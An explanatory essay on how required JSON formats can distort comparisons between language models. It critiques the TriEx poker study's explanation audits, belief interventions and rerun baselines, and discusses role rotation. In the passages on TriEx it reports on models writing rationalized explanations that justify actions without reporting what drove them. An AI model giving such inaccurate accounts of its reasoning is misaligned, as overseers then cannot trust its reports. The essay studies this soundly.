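# Do structured outputs make language-model comparisons measure formatting instead of decisions?

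## Structured outputs and what a model comparison is meant to show

A structured output is a language model's answer in fixed, named fields, which a program can read without interpreting prose. Researchers often compare models by asking each one for such answers and tallying what the fields contain. In an invented poker example, two models receive the same description of a hand: a pair of nines, 120 chips in the pot, and 40 more to stay in. Each must return a few belief fields, including ratings of its hand and of the risk from the opponent, and an action. Model A returns "medium" for its hand, "high" for the risk and "fold" for its action. Model B returns "medium", "low" and "raise". *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models in much this way.

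The natural reading is that model B plays more boldly, but the fields themselves may have produced some of the difference, and both models might have folded if the researcher had let them answer in ordinary sentences. Neither one hand nor ten thousand in the same format can settle this, partly because of how the models produce their answers and partly because of what the comparison is meant to show.

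### From prompt to answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then draws one token at random, favoring the more probable ones, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore produce a fold on one run and a call on the next. The rerun baseline is how often a model's decision changes on repeated runs of the same input. A difference between models or formats means little unless it exceeds that baseline. Because each token becomes part of the text the model reads next, a field name or an opening brace can influence the words that follow.

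A prompt template is the fixed text of a prompt, with slots that a program fills in for each case. In the poker example, the slots hold the cards, the pot and the price of staying in. A schema specifies which fields an answer must contain and which values each may take. In the same example, the action must be "fold", "call" or "raise", and the hand rating must be "weak", "medium" or "strong". Most structured outputs use JSON, a notation programs use to exchange data as names paired with values. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain in *JSONSchemaBench* that JSON Schema, a standard language for writing schemas, can fix the type of a value, the length of a list or the pattern a piece of text must match. A freeform answer has no required format.

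Researchers can obtain JSON from a model in several ways. One is a format request, which asks for JSON in the prompt but doesn't force the model to produce it. The model may follow the format, leave out a field, or add commentary after the closing brace.

Some providers go further and offer a setting called JSON mode. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, says that this mode ensures valid JSON, apart from some edge cases, but doesn't ensure that the answer matches the schema. A model could return only a "move" field when the researcher had asked for "action". The prompt must still ask for JSON, because otherwise the model may produce blank space until it reaches its length limit.

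Constrained decoding enforces the schema as the model writes. After every token, the software uses the schema and the text so far to work out which tokens could legally come next. It sets the probability of all others to zero, and the next token is drawn from the rest. Once the model has written the name of the action field, for example, it can only choose tokens that begin "fold", "call" or "raise", and this restriction can also change the odds among those actions. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that training alone brought a new model to 93% on the company's test of schema-following, and that adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. The guarantee doesn't hold if the model refuses the request or reaches its output limit. It also covers only form, so a valid field can still contain a wrong number. The model fills in the fields in the order the schema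 lists them, so the schema's author decides whether the model's stated beliefs come before or after its action.

In practice, constrained decoding is used together with a prompt that requests the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) left out constrained decoding with prompts that did not mention the format, because it produced incoherent text. A score under constrained decoding therefore usually reflects both the request and the blocking of invalid tokens.

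### Three senses of "decision process"

A researcher who concludes that two models decide differently may mean that their choices depend on the situation in different ways. For example, model A might fold whenever staying in costs more than a third of the pot, while model B folds only with weak cards. The researcher can test this directly from the models' outputs by dealing many hands, recording the actions and comparing the patterns.

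The claim may instead be about which inputs cause a choice. Large bets usually come from aggressive opponents, so a log of hands does not show whether the bet or the opponent made model A fold. To find out, an experimenter has to change only one input, for example by rewriting the description of the opponent while keeping the cards and bets the same. Outputs are still enough to test this kind of claim if the researcher controls the inputs. Asking the model is a poor substitute, because a belief field is also generated text. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, conclude from earlier tests that written reasoning is at best a partial and unreliable record of what produced the answer.

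A more ambitious claim is about the computation inside the model. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the internals of three mid-sized models, found that the models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that they add by manipulating that helix. The models could have produced the same correct sums by carrying digits from column to column, as schoolchildren do. Richardson and colleagues make the general point with an old distinction from cognitive science, in which systems with matching outputs are "weakly equivalent" but may have arrived at those outputs in different ways.

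A language model's errors can hint at how it works internally. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how psychologists infer hidden processes from patterns of error, and the same method can be applied to models. GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. A system that simply stepped through the list should not do so much worse on the shorter one, but the number 30 is more common in ordinary text. Such errors can rule out some explanations, but direct evidence of a mechanism requires access to the model's internals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated the mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku in this way. For many leading models, nobody outside the company has that access. Even with it, telling whether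 two models share a mechanism is a separate research problem, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a method for estimating this.

So a comparison based on answers can show, at most, how choices depend on the situation and which inputs drive them. This is worth measuring, and for such comparisons it is the useful meaning of "decision process", as distinct from the explanation a model writes. Two models that reliably give different answers to an identical prompt must differ internally, but the difference might lie in how they weigh a pair of nines or in how well they fill in several fields in a set order. Ku and colleagues recall the psychologist's distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the behaviour that appears under particular conditions, which here include the required format.

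### Two models in two formats

A format effect is a change in results that the required format causes while the task stays the same. A model-format interaction occurs when the format effect differs between models, so the gap between them depends on the format. The invented figures below are the percentages of hands each model folds when facing the same bet.

| What JSON does to the gap | A, freeform | B, freeform | Gap | A, JSON | B, JSON | Gap | Change in gap |
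|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone (both models shift equally) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Shrinks it | 70 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Opens it | 50 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| Reverses it | 40 | 55 | −15 | 60 | 40 | 20 | +35 |

The JSON columns are the same in every row, so a researcher who collects only JSON answers sees model A fold 60% of the time and model B 40%, and cannot tell which row is true. In the top row, model A is more cautious in both formats, and JSON makes both models fold more. In the row where the gap shrinks, JSON hides half of a large difference. In the row where the gap opens, the two models fold equally often without JSON. In the last row, which model is more cautious depends on the format.

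The gap between the models in JSON is the sum of a general difference between them and an extra difference specific to JSON. Testing only in JSON measures the sum, not its two parts. More hands, more reruns or a wider range of poker situations make the estimate of the sum more precise but don't separate the parts, since the extra difference may be present in every situation. A second format helps separate them by showing how much the gap changes with format (the interaction, in the last column of the table), and several formats do this better.

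Each row has counterparts in published measurements. Lee and colleagues tested two Qwen models on graduate-level science questions. The models scored 52.0% and 40.6% in freeform answers. When the prompt asked for JSON, both lost a little over seven points, and the gap between them barely changed, from 11.4 points to 11.9. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports shrinkage on tasks where the models could choose among equally good answers, such as naming a tree. When answering in a data format, the models with the most unusual answers moved towards the common one, while those that already gave common answers changed little.

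Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that putting a detailed JSON schema in the prompt opened a gap between two models that were nearly tied on hard competition mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% when they reasoned freely, but 88.7% and 52.5% with the schema. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that hit the length limit before they were complete, so the 36-point gap is a poor measure of mathematical ability. Lee and colleagues found a reversal when they gave logic puzzles to gpt-5.4-nano and grok-4.1-fast. Grok led by 72.8% to 65.4% in freeform answers, but gpt-5.4-nano led by about 78.9% to 76.8% when the prompt requested JSON. The second lead is narrow and might not survive a rerun, though the 9.5-point swing between formats is harder to dismiss.

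Psychological testing has the same problem. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", whose score reflects both the trait under study and the procedure used to measure it. One of their examples was a 1934 study of schoolchildren, in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The scores depended more on the method than on the trait. Campbell and Fiske concluded that separating the effects of trait and method requires more than one of each. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies their scheme to language models, with paraphrase and translation among the methods.

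Their argument applies to freeform answers as well. Prose is also a method, and some models may handle it better than others, so there is no special reason to think the freeform columns of the table show the models as they truly are. A difference between models is general only if it holds across formats.

### Why researchers use schemas anyway

The practical case for schemas is strong. A program can instantly score a field that contains "fold", and a poker engine can act on it. A sentence such as "I would probably let this one go unless the price improves" needs interpretation by a person, which is slow, or by a second language model, which can introduce errors of its own.

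Schemas also make answers comparable. If model A's prose mentions the opponent and model B's does not, the opponent may have had no influence on B's choice, or B may just have written less. With a required field, both models have to answer the same question. Schemas also leave fewer unusable answers when the software enforces them. OpenAI reported in 2024 that an older model, gpt-4-0613, matched complex schemas less than 40% of the time in the company's tests, compared with 100% for its newer model with constrained decoding. Unusable answers waste data, and if one model fails more often than another and the researcher discards the failures, the two scores no longer cover the same hands.

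Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% used structured formats such as JSON for at least some answers and 8.6% used them for all. They ask benchmark designers to assess how much the format affects performance, test formatting skill separately, and allow retries, but they do not advise against structured formats.

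The JSON result is the right one for a company choosing a model for a program that reads JSON. Lee and colleagues call structured output the default interface between language models and software, and such a company has little use for a score in prose. The four rows of the table are equivalent for that company, because model A will fold more often in the product whether the reason is caution or a reaction to the fields. Campbell and Fiske allowed for this. They held that what counts as trait and what counts as method depends on the tester's purpose, so one tester can want to measure what another treats as a nuisance. But the company cannot use this result to describe model A as the more cautious model in general.

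However, it is not enough for the test and the product to both use JSON. Fan ran GPT-4o-mini on the same hard mathematics problems under several output setups. The model solved 60% in free text, 51% in JSON mode (a drop small enough to be chance) and 34% when the prompt requested a long, detailed schema. When forced to submit its answer as the inputs to a software function, it wrote almost no reasoning and solved 10%. The setups differed both in how much the model had to write and in how strictly the software enforced the format, so these figures can't be used to rank them. They do mean that a test in JSON mode is weak evidence about a product that relies on forced function calls.

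## The TriEx poker study and its argument for real model differences

TriEx is a method for checking whether a language model's explanation of a decision matches the decision. Wang and colleagues tested it on poker. They seated six models at the same tables, made each one explain every move in fixed fields before making it, and had language models grade the explanations. In an appendix, they respond to the objection that the fields might have produced the results, arguing that the outputs reflect real differences between the models. They also print their prompts in full and report how often decisions changed on a rerun, so readers can check the argument.

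### Players, profiles and auditors

The game was no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and there are up to four rounds of betting: before any shared cards appear (preflop) and after the first three (the flop), the fourth (the turn) and the fifth (the river). The models were GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Grok-3-Mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama-4-Maverick, all released in 2025. Five rule-based programs with fixed styles also played. One entered few pots and seldom raised, while another, the "maniac", bet aggressively regardless of its cards. The researchers ran 50 matches of 30 hands each and did not tell the models who their opponents were. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, to a low 0.2.

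At each turn the prompt gave a model its cards, the pot, the price of staying in, the recent actions and a profile of each opponent. It then required a self-explanation, which opened with one or two short sentences. After these the model had to:

- rate its hand as weak, medium or strong
- give its attitude to risk and pick a goal from a menu of four, such as "minimize_loss" or "bluff"
- rate the risk from its opponents, name at most one opponent profile that had influenced it, and add a short reason
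- state the type of action it intended and how risky that action was

The model then output its decision as a line of JSON with an action and an amount. Software converted any illegal action to a legal one and played it.

The models wrote the profiles themselves. After each hand, a model rated every opponent from 0 to 1 on five traits: risk tolerance, aggressiveness, bluff frequency, tendency to call, and willingness to go to a showdown. It also wrote one sentence describing the opponent's style and another justifying the update. The software limited changes in each rating to 0.05 per hand.

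A language model acting as auditor then assessed each decision. It received the game state, a computed estimate of hand strength, the explanation and the action, and gave scores from 1 to 5, including one for overall faithfulness. It also judged whether the explanation was probably a rationalization, one that justifies the action without reporting what led to it. Wang and colleagues used several models as auditors, including the six players, and also scored the same decisions with a rule-based program.

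### The argument from uniformity

Wang and colleagues argue in the appendix that if the outputs mainly reflected compliance with the schema, "one would expect relatively uniform behavior under the same prompt structure". The outputs were far from uniform. They cite variation between stages of the game, between simple and complex decisions, and between models. They also cite experiments in which they changed a model's beliefs about an opponent. Their table for complexity is a breakdown by stage, so it is not separate evidence from the variation between stages.

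The auditors' average faithfulness score was 3.92 preflop, 3.03 on the flop, 2.88 on the turn and 2.86 on the river. The share of explanations they judged to be rationalizations rose from 31% preflop to 61% on the flop. This is good evidence against an extreme version of the objection, in which models fill the fields with the same stock answers whatever the cards. However, all six models' scores fell between preflop and the flop, so the drop can't show that the models decide differently from one another.

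It also isn't clear that worse explanations account for the whole fall. The rule-based program's average only dropped from 4.49 to 4.13. The auditors seem to have found the later stages harder to mark, since every auditor's agreement with a rule-based reference fell. Gemini's correlation with it fell from 0.36 preflop to 0.12 on the flop. The format may have contributed too. Two short sentences and a three-way rating may be enough to explain folding a poor hand preflop, but they leave out much more of what matters on the river.

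The variation between models is more relevant. Average marks ranged from 3.19 for Llama to 4.06 for DeepSeek under the same schema. But the argument assumes that a schema affects every model in the same way. If it affects models differently, as it did with Fan's two Claude models, their behavior would also vary under a single schema, so the variation can't show whether the models really differ or the format causes the difference.

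A format can also shrink a real difference between models, so uniform results would not have settled the question. The prediction in the appendix holds only if complying with the schema means the same thing for every model, but models vary considerably in how well they comply.

Some of the variation in marks simply reflects how many of each model's decisions came preflop. The auditors gave higher marks at that stage, so folding early and often would raise a model's average. The averages that Wang and colleagues report for each model at each stage imply that roughly four-fifths of DeepSeek's decisions came preflop, compared with about two-fifths of GPT-4.1-mini's. The last column below recalculates each model's average as if its decisions had been split among the stages in the same proportions as those of all six models combined.

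| Model | Average mark | Preflop | Flop | Average with the same mix of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.06 | 4.32 | 3.07 | 3.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.92 | 4.10 | 3.08 | 3.76 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 3.74 | 4.03 | 2.73 | 3.58 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 3.46 | 3.74 | 3.23 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.25 | 3.60 | 3.17 | 3.38 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 3.19 | 3.63 | 2.73 | 3.23 |

The gap between top and bottom shrinks from 0.87 to 0.65, and the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4.1-mini from 0.81 to 0.50. The order stays the same, so the mix of stages doesn't explain all of the difference between models. On the flop alone, though, Grok comes first and GPT-4.1-mini second. Staying in more hands may well be a real difference in how GPT-4.1-mini plays, but that is different from explaining itself less faithfully.

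### Marks for filling in the form

The auditor's prompt sets strict limits on the marks for incomplete explanations. An explanation that does not state the strength of the hand can score at most 2 for hand-strength consistency, and one that does not state an attitude to risk can score at most 3 for risk attitude. An explanation that ignores the opponent profiles scores 1 for its use of them. No rule ties the overall mark to a missing field, but the auditor has to write the overall mark last, and it is unlikely to give a 5 after giving 2, 3 and 1.

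A model with a pair of nines might fold and write, "The price is too high against someone who rarely bluffs," but leave out the hand rating. That sentence may be the true reason for the fold, yet the auditor must still mark the explanation down. Another model might write "medium", "conservative" and "minimize_loss", fold, and get good marks, even though those answers would fit almost any fold. The score therefore measures form-filling as well as faithfulness. The problem is small if all six models nearly always filled in every field, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often each model left fields out.

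The rule-based program also penalizes missing or vague claims, so it is not an independent check here. Its marks correlate at 0.78 with the auditors' marks, but some of that agreement may come from both penalizing the same gaps. The program also classed nearly all of the 278 high-risk actions as rationalized, compared with 11% of the rest, so a model that often makes big bets will lose marks almost regardless of what it writes.

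The auditor also compares the model's rating of its hand with the computed one, and gives a mark of 2 or less if they don't match. But a model can be wrong about its hand and still report its reasoning accurately. If it takes a pair of nines for a strong hand and raises for that reason, "strong" is a faithful explanation of a poor decision. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* found that models do misunderstand facts about the game, and that their actions sometimes depart from their reasoning. Only the second problem makes an explanation unfaithful, but TriEx's auditors would mark down both. Wang and colleagues describe the computed estimate of hand strength as one of the inputs to each decision, which would make mismatches harder to excuse, but the prompt they print has no labeled slot for it.

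Experiments can test an explanation more directly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) turns explanations into claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change how often a model behaves in a certain way, by at least 30 percentage points from a measured baseline. The researchers can then compare each claim with the edit's measured effect. In a poker version, if a model's stated reason for folding was that its opponent rarely bluffs, researchers would change the prompt to say that the opponent bluffs constantly and see whether the model still folds. A missing field would not count against the model in such a test.

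A related problem is that the prompts never define risk tolerance, one of the profile fields. The playing prompt has a heading for definitions of the five traits but lists only their names, and the profiling prompt explains just two of the others. The models' ratings of their opponents' aggressiveness quickly settled into similar orders, but their ratings of risk tolerance did not, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have different internal meanings for "risk". They may be right, but two models could also judge an opponent identically and give it different numbers because they interpreted the label differently. DeepSeek's risk-tolerance ratings best matched how seldom an opponent folded, GPT-4.1-mini's how often it raised, and Llama's how often it chose to put money in the pot. (These matches are shaky, since each rests on five rule-based opponents and the researchers picked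 the best-fitting statistic from a set.) Adding a one-line definition to the prompt would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### An explanation that comes before the action

Wang and colleagues placed the explanation before the action so that it would reflect reasoning done in advance. This prevents a model from inventing a reason for JSON it has already written. But the model then reads the explanation when it writes the JSON, and the explanation already contains a hand rating, a goal and even a type of action. A model that has written "conservative" and "minimize_loss" is presumably more likely to fold than it was before. So the template may change the decision as well as the description of it.

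Requests for explanations have changed models' choices in other tasks involving risk. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared models' choices when they were asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. Asking for one sentence moved most conversational models closer to the choices of an ideally rational agent, but Claude-4.5-Haiku moved further from those choices with either kind of explanation. If TriEx's models responded as unevenly to its explanation fields, some of the differences in their play would come from the template.

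Language models seem to use a belief differently when it is stated in words. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three models in several games, including a simplified poker with 20 cards and three players. They trained probes, simple statistical models that take a language model's internal activity as input, to predict hidden facts such as an opponent's card. In four of five settings, the probes were more accurate than the model's own stated guesses. When the researchers added the probe's prediction to the prompt, the models' mix of actions changed considerably, although they did not reliably win more. In TriEx the models write their own beliefs, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it makes it hard to assume that belief fields record a model's thinking without affecting its decision.

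Evidence also suggests that a model's beliefs and actions are correlated while it reasons. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used probes to follow a model's beliefs through repeated games against simple opponents, one of which copied the model's previous move. In almost half the rounds against this opponent, the model ended up with the wrong belief about who it was playing. It learned to cooperate when its belief was right, but its probability of defecting rose above one half when its belief was wrong. This is a correlation, so something earlier in the game may have caused both the belief and the action.

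None of these studies shows that the fields changed how TriEx's models played. To find out, Wang and colleagues would have had to run the same hands with the action first or with no explanation, which they did not do.

### Changing a belief about an opponent

The best evidence in the appendix ought to be the belief interventions, because here the researchers changed something and watched what happened. They took decisions that the models had already made, altered one number in an opponent's profile, and asked for the decision again. The JSON structure and the wording of the prompt stayed the same. They changed the number with this formula, where *p* is the original rating:

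p′ = σ(logit(p) + 2.5)

The logit of *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and σ converts a logit back into a number between 0 and 1. Adding 2.5 to the logit multiplies the odds by e^2.5, or about 12. An aggressiveness rating of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, which become about 12 to 1, so the new rating is 0.92. A rating of 0.2 becomes 0.75. A downward intervention subtracts 2.5 instead, which lowers 0.5 to 0.08. These changes are large, since a model in normal play would need at least nine hands to raise an opponent's rating from 0.5 to 0.92.

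Wang and colleagues report that changing the aggressiveness rating altered 26% of decisions on average, with a "directional consistency" (agreement with the expected direction) of 0.89. The figures for risk tolerance were 27% and 0.88. They conclude that the models' beliefs about opponents affect their decisions in ways that random variation cannot explain.

A decision can also change by chance, so the rerun baseline matters. For aggressiveness, the researchers repeated the decisions 50 times for each model and direction, with both the original profile and the altered one. The first two columns of figures below give the share of decisions that differed from the original log when the researchers lowered the rating and when they left it alone. The last two give the change in how often the model raised, in percentage points, after each kind of intervention.

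| Model | Changed, rating lowered | Changed, plain rerun | Raises, rating up | Raises, rating down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.21% | 28.36% | +0.98 | −0.77 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 14.62% | 15.43% | +0.65 | −0.94 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 23.17% | 22.51% | misprinted | +0.99 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 26.54% | 25.41% | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 31.25% | 28.50% | −0.08 | −0.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.64% | 27.51% | +4.15 | +3.84 |

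DeepSeek changed 28.21% of its decisions after the researchers lowered the opponent's aggressiveness rating, and 28.36% when they changed nothing. The two figures are also close for most of the other models, and they remain close when the rating is raised instead. Llama is the exception, with a difference of 2.75 points when the rating is lowered and slightly more when it is raised. The 2.75 points are several times the difference expected by chance, given the reported variation between runs. Even so, chance accounts for most of the 31% of decisions that Llama changed.

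The direction of the changes is no clearer. If a belief about aggressiveness drives raising, increasing and decreasing that belief should move the raise rate in opposite directions. This happens for DeepSeek and Gemini, by about a point each way. But Qwen's raise rate rose about four points after both interventions, while Grok's and Llama's fell slightly after both. DeepSeek's largest changes were in folding, which fell about five points after both interventions. The GPT-4.1-mini row for the upward intervention contains an error. Its changes in folding, calling and raising sum to 3.4 points instead of zero, and it lists a change rate of 0.16% where the rerun table has 22.43%.

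Each profile includes a sentence about the opponent's style alongside the numbers, and this sentence stayed fixed, which may have weakened the effect. If the prompt showed that sentence, a model could have read that an opponent was passive right next to an aggressiveness score of 0.92. On the other hand, the prompt includes an instruction to use the profiles and a field for naming the profile that influenced the model, so the effect might be weaker in a prompt without them.

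### Rerun noise and direction

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that plain reruns change about as many decisions as the interventions do. They argue that changes between reruns are random and so should have no particular direction, whereas changes after an intervention line up with the intervention's direction. Their evidence is the directional consistency of about 0.9.

The reply's logic is sound, because two conditions can change equally many decisions while only one of them shifts decisions in a consistent direction. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task in which models read a biography and say whether its subject is a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender in the text changed Qwen3-32B's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless paraphrase did. But switching a biography to female lowered the model's log-odds of "professor",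 a measure of how strongly it leaned towards that answer, by about half a unit. The effect was consistent but almost never large enough to flip an answer. So the near-equal change rates in TriEx do not prove that the interventions had no effect.

The argument then depends on directional consistency, but the paper gives no formula for it and doesn't say which direction it expects. A player who learns that an opponent is more aggressive might sensibly raise more often, or call more often because the opponent's bets are weaker evidence of a good hand. Most importantly, the paper gives no directional figure for the plain reruns, so a reader can't tell what value chance alone would produce.

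The other results make it hard to read the measure as covering only the decisions that changed, with nine out of ten of those moving as expected. DeepSeek changed about 28% of its decisions. If nine in ten of those changes had gone one way, the net movement would have been more than a fifth of all decisions, but DeepSeek's use of any one action shifted by less than six points. The reading would still be possible if the expected direction varied from hand to hand, so that the movements cancelled out, but the paper doesn't mention this.

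The figures fit better if the measure covers all decisions and counts an unchanged one as consistent. An intervention with no effect would then still score well. If 28% of decisions change and half of those go the wrong way by chance, 14% of all decisions are inconsistent and the score is 0.86. The reported values follow this pattern fairly closely. Gemini changed the fewest decisions and has the highest scores, while Llama's lowest score, 0.78, is where it changed the most decisions, 40%. If changes went either way at random, the average score for aggressiveness would be 0.87, leaving out the misprinted row, and the reported average is 0.89. This is an inference from the numbers, and the researchers may have calculated something else. If it is right, reruns without any intervention would score close to 0.9.

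The claim that rerun noise has no direction is true when two fresh runs are compared, but TriEx's figures for direction compare fresh runs with a single log of the original games. If Qwen happened to raise unusually rarely in that log, every later run would show more raising, whatever the researchers did to the profile. This would explain why upward and downward interventions sometimes move a model the same way. GPT-4.1-mini's results also fit this explanation, because its plain rerun differed from the log in 22.5% of decisions but from the run with the lowered rating in only 18.0%.

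Both comparisons share any oddities in the log, so subtracting the result of the downward intervention from that of the upward one removes them. For raising, the difference is positive in all five models with usable figures, ranging from 0.03 points for Grok to 1.75 for DeepSeek and averaging just under one point. Calling falls by a similar amount. This may be a real effect of the belief, and it is the most favorable evidence for Wang and colleagues in their tables, but it is very small for such a large change in the rating. The same subtraction for risk tolerance gives some positive and some negative results, and the paper reports no rerun baseline for that trait.

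### A test that could settle it

Some other studies have reported the missing comparison. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measured how far an influence in the prompt shifted models' choices, then reran the baseline and measured the shift between the two baselines in the same units. On medical triage questions, the influence moved choices by 15.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a plain rerun. Sobotka and colleagues also state a chance level for their interventions, which is 50%. They altered a model's internal activity to suggest, for instance, that an opponent held a higher card, and checked whether the model's play moved closer to how it played when the opponent did hold one. The result was around 70% in simple two-action games, but about 50% for one of the models in poker. Their method also takes the expected direction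 from the model's own play, so it doesn't depend on a guess about how a good player should respond.

A rerun baseline is necessary but may not be enough, because any edit to a prompt can change a model's answers. Yang and colleagues found that changing a patient's gender altered a model's answers to 14.9% of medical questions, and that paraphrasing one sentence altered 14.1%. In another experiment, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than resampling the same prompt would produce, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect beyond that of a paraphrase of similar size. TriEx changes only a number, which avoids most wording problems. But changing 0.50 to 0.92 is still an edit, and a model might react to an extreme number without drawing any conclusion about the opponent.

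In a decisive test for TriEx, the researchers would choose a signed measure, such as the probability of raising, and write down in advance which way each intervention should move it. They would run every decision many times with the rating increased, decreased and unchanged. They would also make an edit of the same size to a number that should not matter, such as one in the profile of an opponent who has already folded. They would then subtract the raise rate under the decreased rating from the raise rate under the increased one. They would compare the result with the differences between batches of unedited reruns, randomly labeled "up" and "down", and with the differences that the irrelevant edit produces. If the belief matters, the result should differ clearly from both.

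Wang and colleagues could do part of this with their existing runs. They have 50 plain reruns for each model and direction, and could calculate directional consistency for those as they did for the interventions. If the reruns also score about 0.87, the reported 0.89 is weak evidence. If they score far lower, the reply about direction holds up.

Even a clear success would support a narrower conclusion than the appendix draws. It would show that a model's belief about its opponent affects that model's choices. But if Llama responded to the belief three times as strongly as Gemini, Llama might give more weight to its opponents, or the profile fields might suit it better. The interventions vary the belief, but every run used the same fields in the same order, so the results would fit either explanation.

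## What identical templates hold fixed across models and roles

TriEx gave every model the same template within each role, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences come from the models, not the prompts. Identical text does rule out the possibility that the researchers told the models different things. But models can still treat the same text as different instructions, and using one template for every player does not show whether players can be compared with auditors.

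### Within a role and across roles

A role is the job a prompt gives a model, such as player, opponent profiler or auditor in TriEx. Suppose models A and B both play using the same template, so they read the same description of each hand and fill in the same fields. If model A folds more often, it can't be because only its prompt warned against losing chips.

A separate control keeps the wording and output format the same across roles. The prompts can't be identical because the jobs differ, but a researcher can describe the hand in the same words and ask every role to rate the opponent's risk as "low", "medium" or "high". If model A then gives higher ratings as a player than as an auditor, different rating scales can't be the reason.

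TriEx lacks this second control, since its players choose from short lists of words while its profilers and auditors give numbers on two different scales. GPT-4.1-mini came fifth of six when auditors marked the players' explanations, but first when it audited opponent profiles, where its judgments had a correlation of 0.72 with the opponents' measured behavior. Qwen3-32B came second as a player and last as an auditor of profiles, with a correlation of 0.12. Because the job and the form changed together, GPT-4.1-mini's reversal could equally mean that it is better suited to auditing than to playing or that it copes better with the auditor's fields.

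### Rotating models through roles

Neither control helps if each model fills only one role. Suppose model A always plays, model B always profiles and model C always audits, and A rates opponents as high-risk far more often than the others do. Model A may be more prone to high-risk ratings than B and C, or any model might give more of them when its own chips are at stake. The data can't distinguish these explanations because every comparison between models is also a comparison between roles.

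In a rotation, every model fills every role:

| Round | Player | Profiler | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The researcher now has nine results instead of three, and can compare models A, B and C by averaging each model's results over the three roles, or compare the roles by averaging over the models. The individual results also show whether a model behaves unusually in one role.

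Three rounds are not enough when one role's output feeds into another. In this rotation, model A always plays with profiles written by model B, so A might fold because B's profiles are alarming. Running all six assignments fixes this, because A then plays with B's profiles in one round and C's in another. Giving every player the same stored profiles also fixes it and takes fewer runs.

In *The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026), six models each played the same party in an invented maritime dispute throughout ten games in English and ten in Turkish. Another model scored how coercive their statements were on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.87 and Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 0.48. But DeepSeek-R1 always played an institutional auditor and Gemini always played the leading power of an alliance, so we can't tell from these scores which model is more coercive.

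The comparison between languages is safer, since each model kept its role in both. Llama-4's score rose from 0.645 in English to 0.765 in Turkish, while Gemini's fell from 0.480 to 0.185. Mehmetcik attributes such differences to the models' architecture and training, though he acknowledges not rotating the roles. Llama always stood in for Greece in a dispute modeled on the one between Greece and Turkey, and that role might bring out harsher language in Turkish whichever model played it.

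Other researchers have built rotation into their designs. *Skill Issue* (2026) tested whether models play games equally well in eight languages, and ran 400 games in each seating order for every pair of languages. Without the swap, the advantage of moving first in tic-tac-toe could have been mistaken for an advantage of playing in English. *MINDGAMES* (2026) compared each model's win rate in a role with its own average over all roles. In the word game Codenames the differences centered on zero, but in a game of hidden identities the mafia role consistently did better than the detective, doctor and villagers. It recommends reporting results for each role alongside the overall score.

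### Separating a model from its persona

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, applied the same idea to a simulated social network. Each agent had a persona with a name, a short biography and up to five old posts, taken from Moltbook, a real platform for AI agents. Each agent ran on one of five open-weight models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers split the personas into equal groups, assigned a model to each group, and rotated the models among the groups between runs, so the same persona ran on different models.

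They measured how many comments each agent's posts attracted. The same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post when it ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Mistral's Magistral-Small. They then calculated how much of the variation in comments per post the model and the persona could each account for.

| Models in the network | Runs | Explained by model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
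| Three | 90 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 24 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

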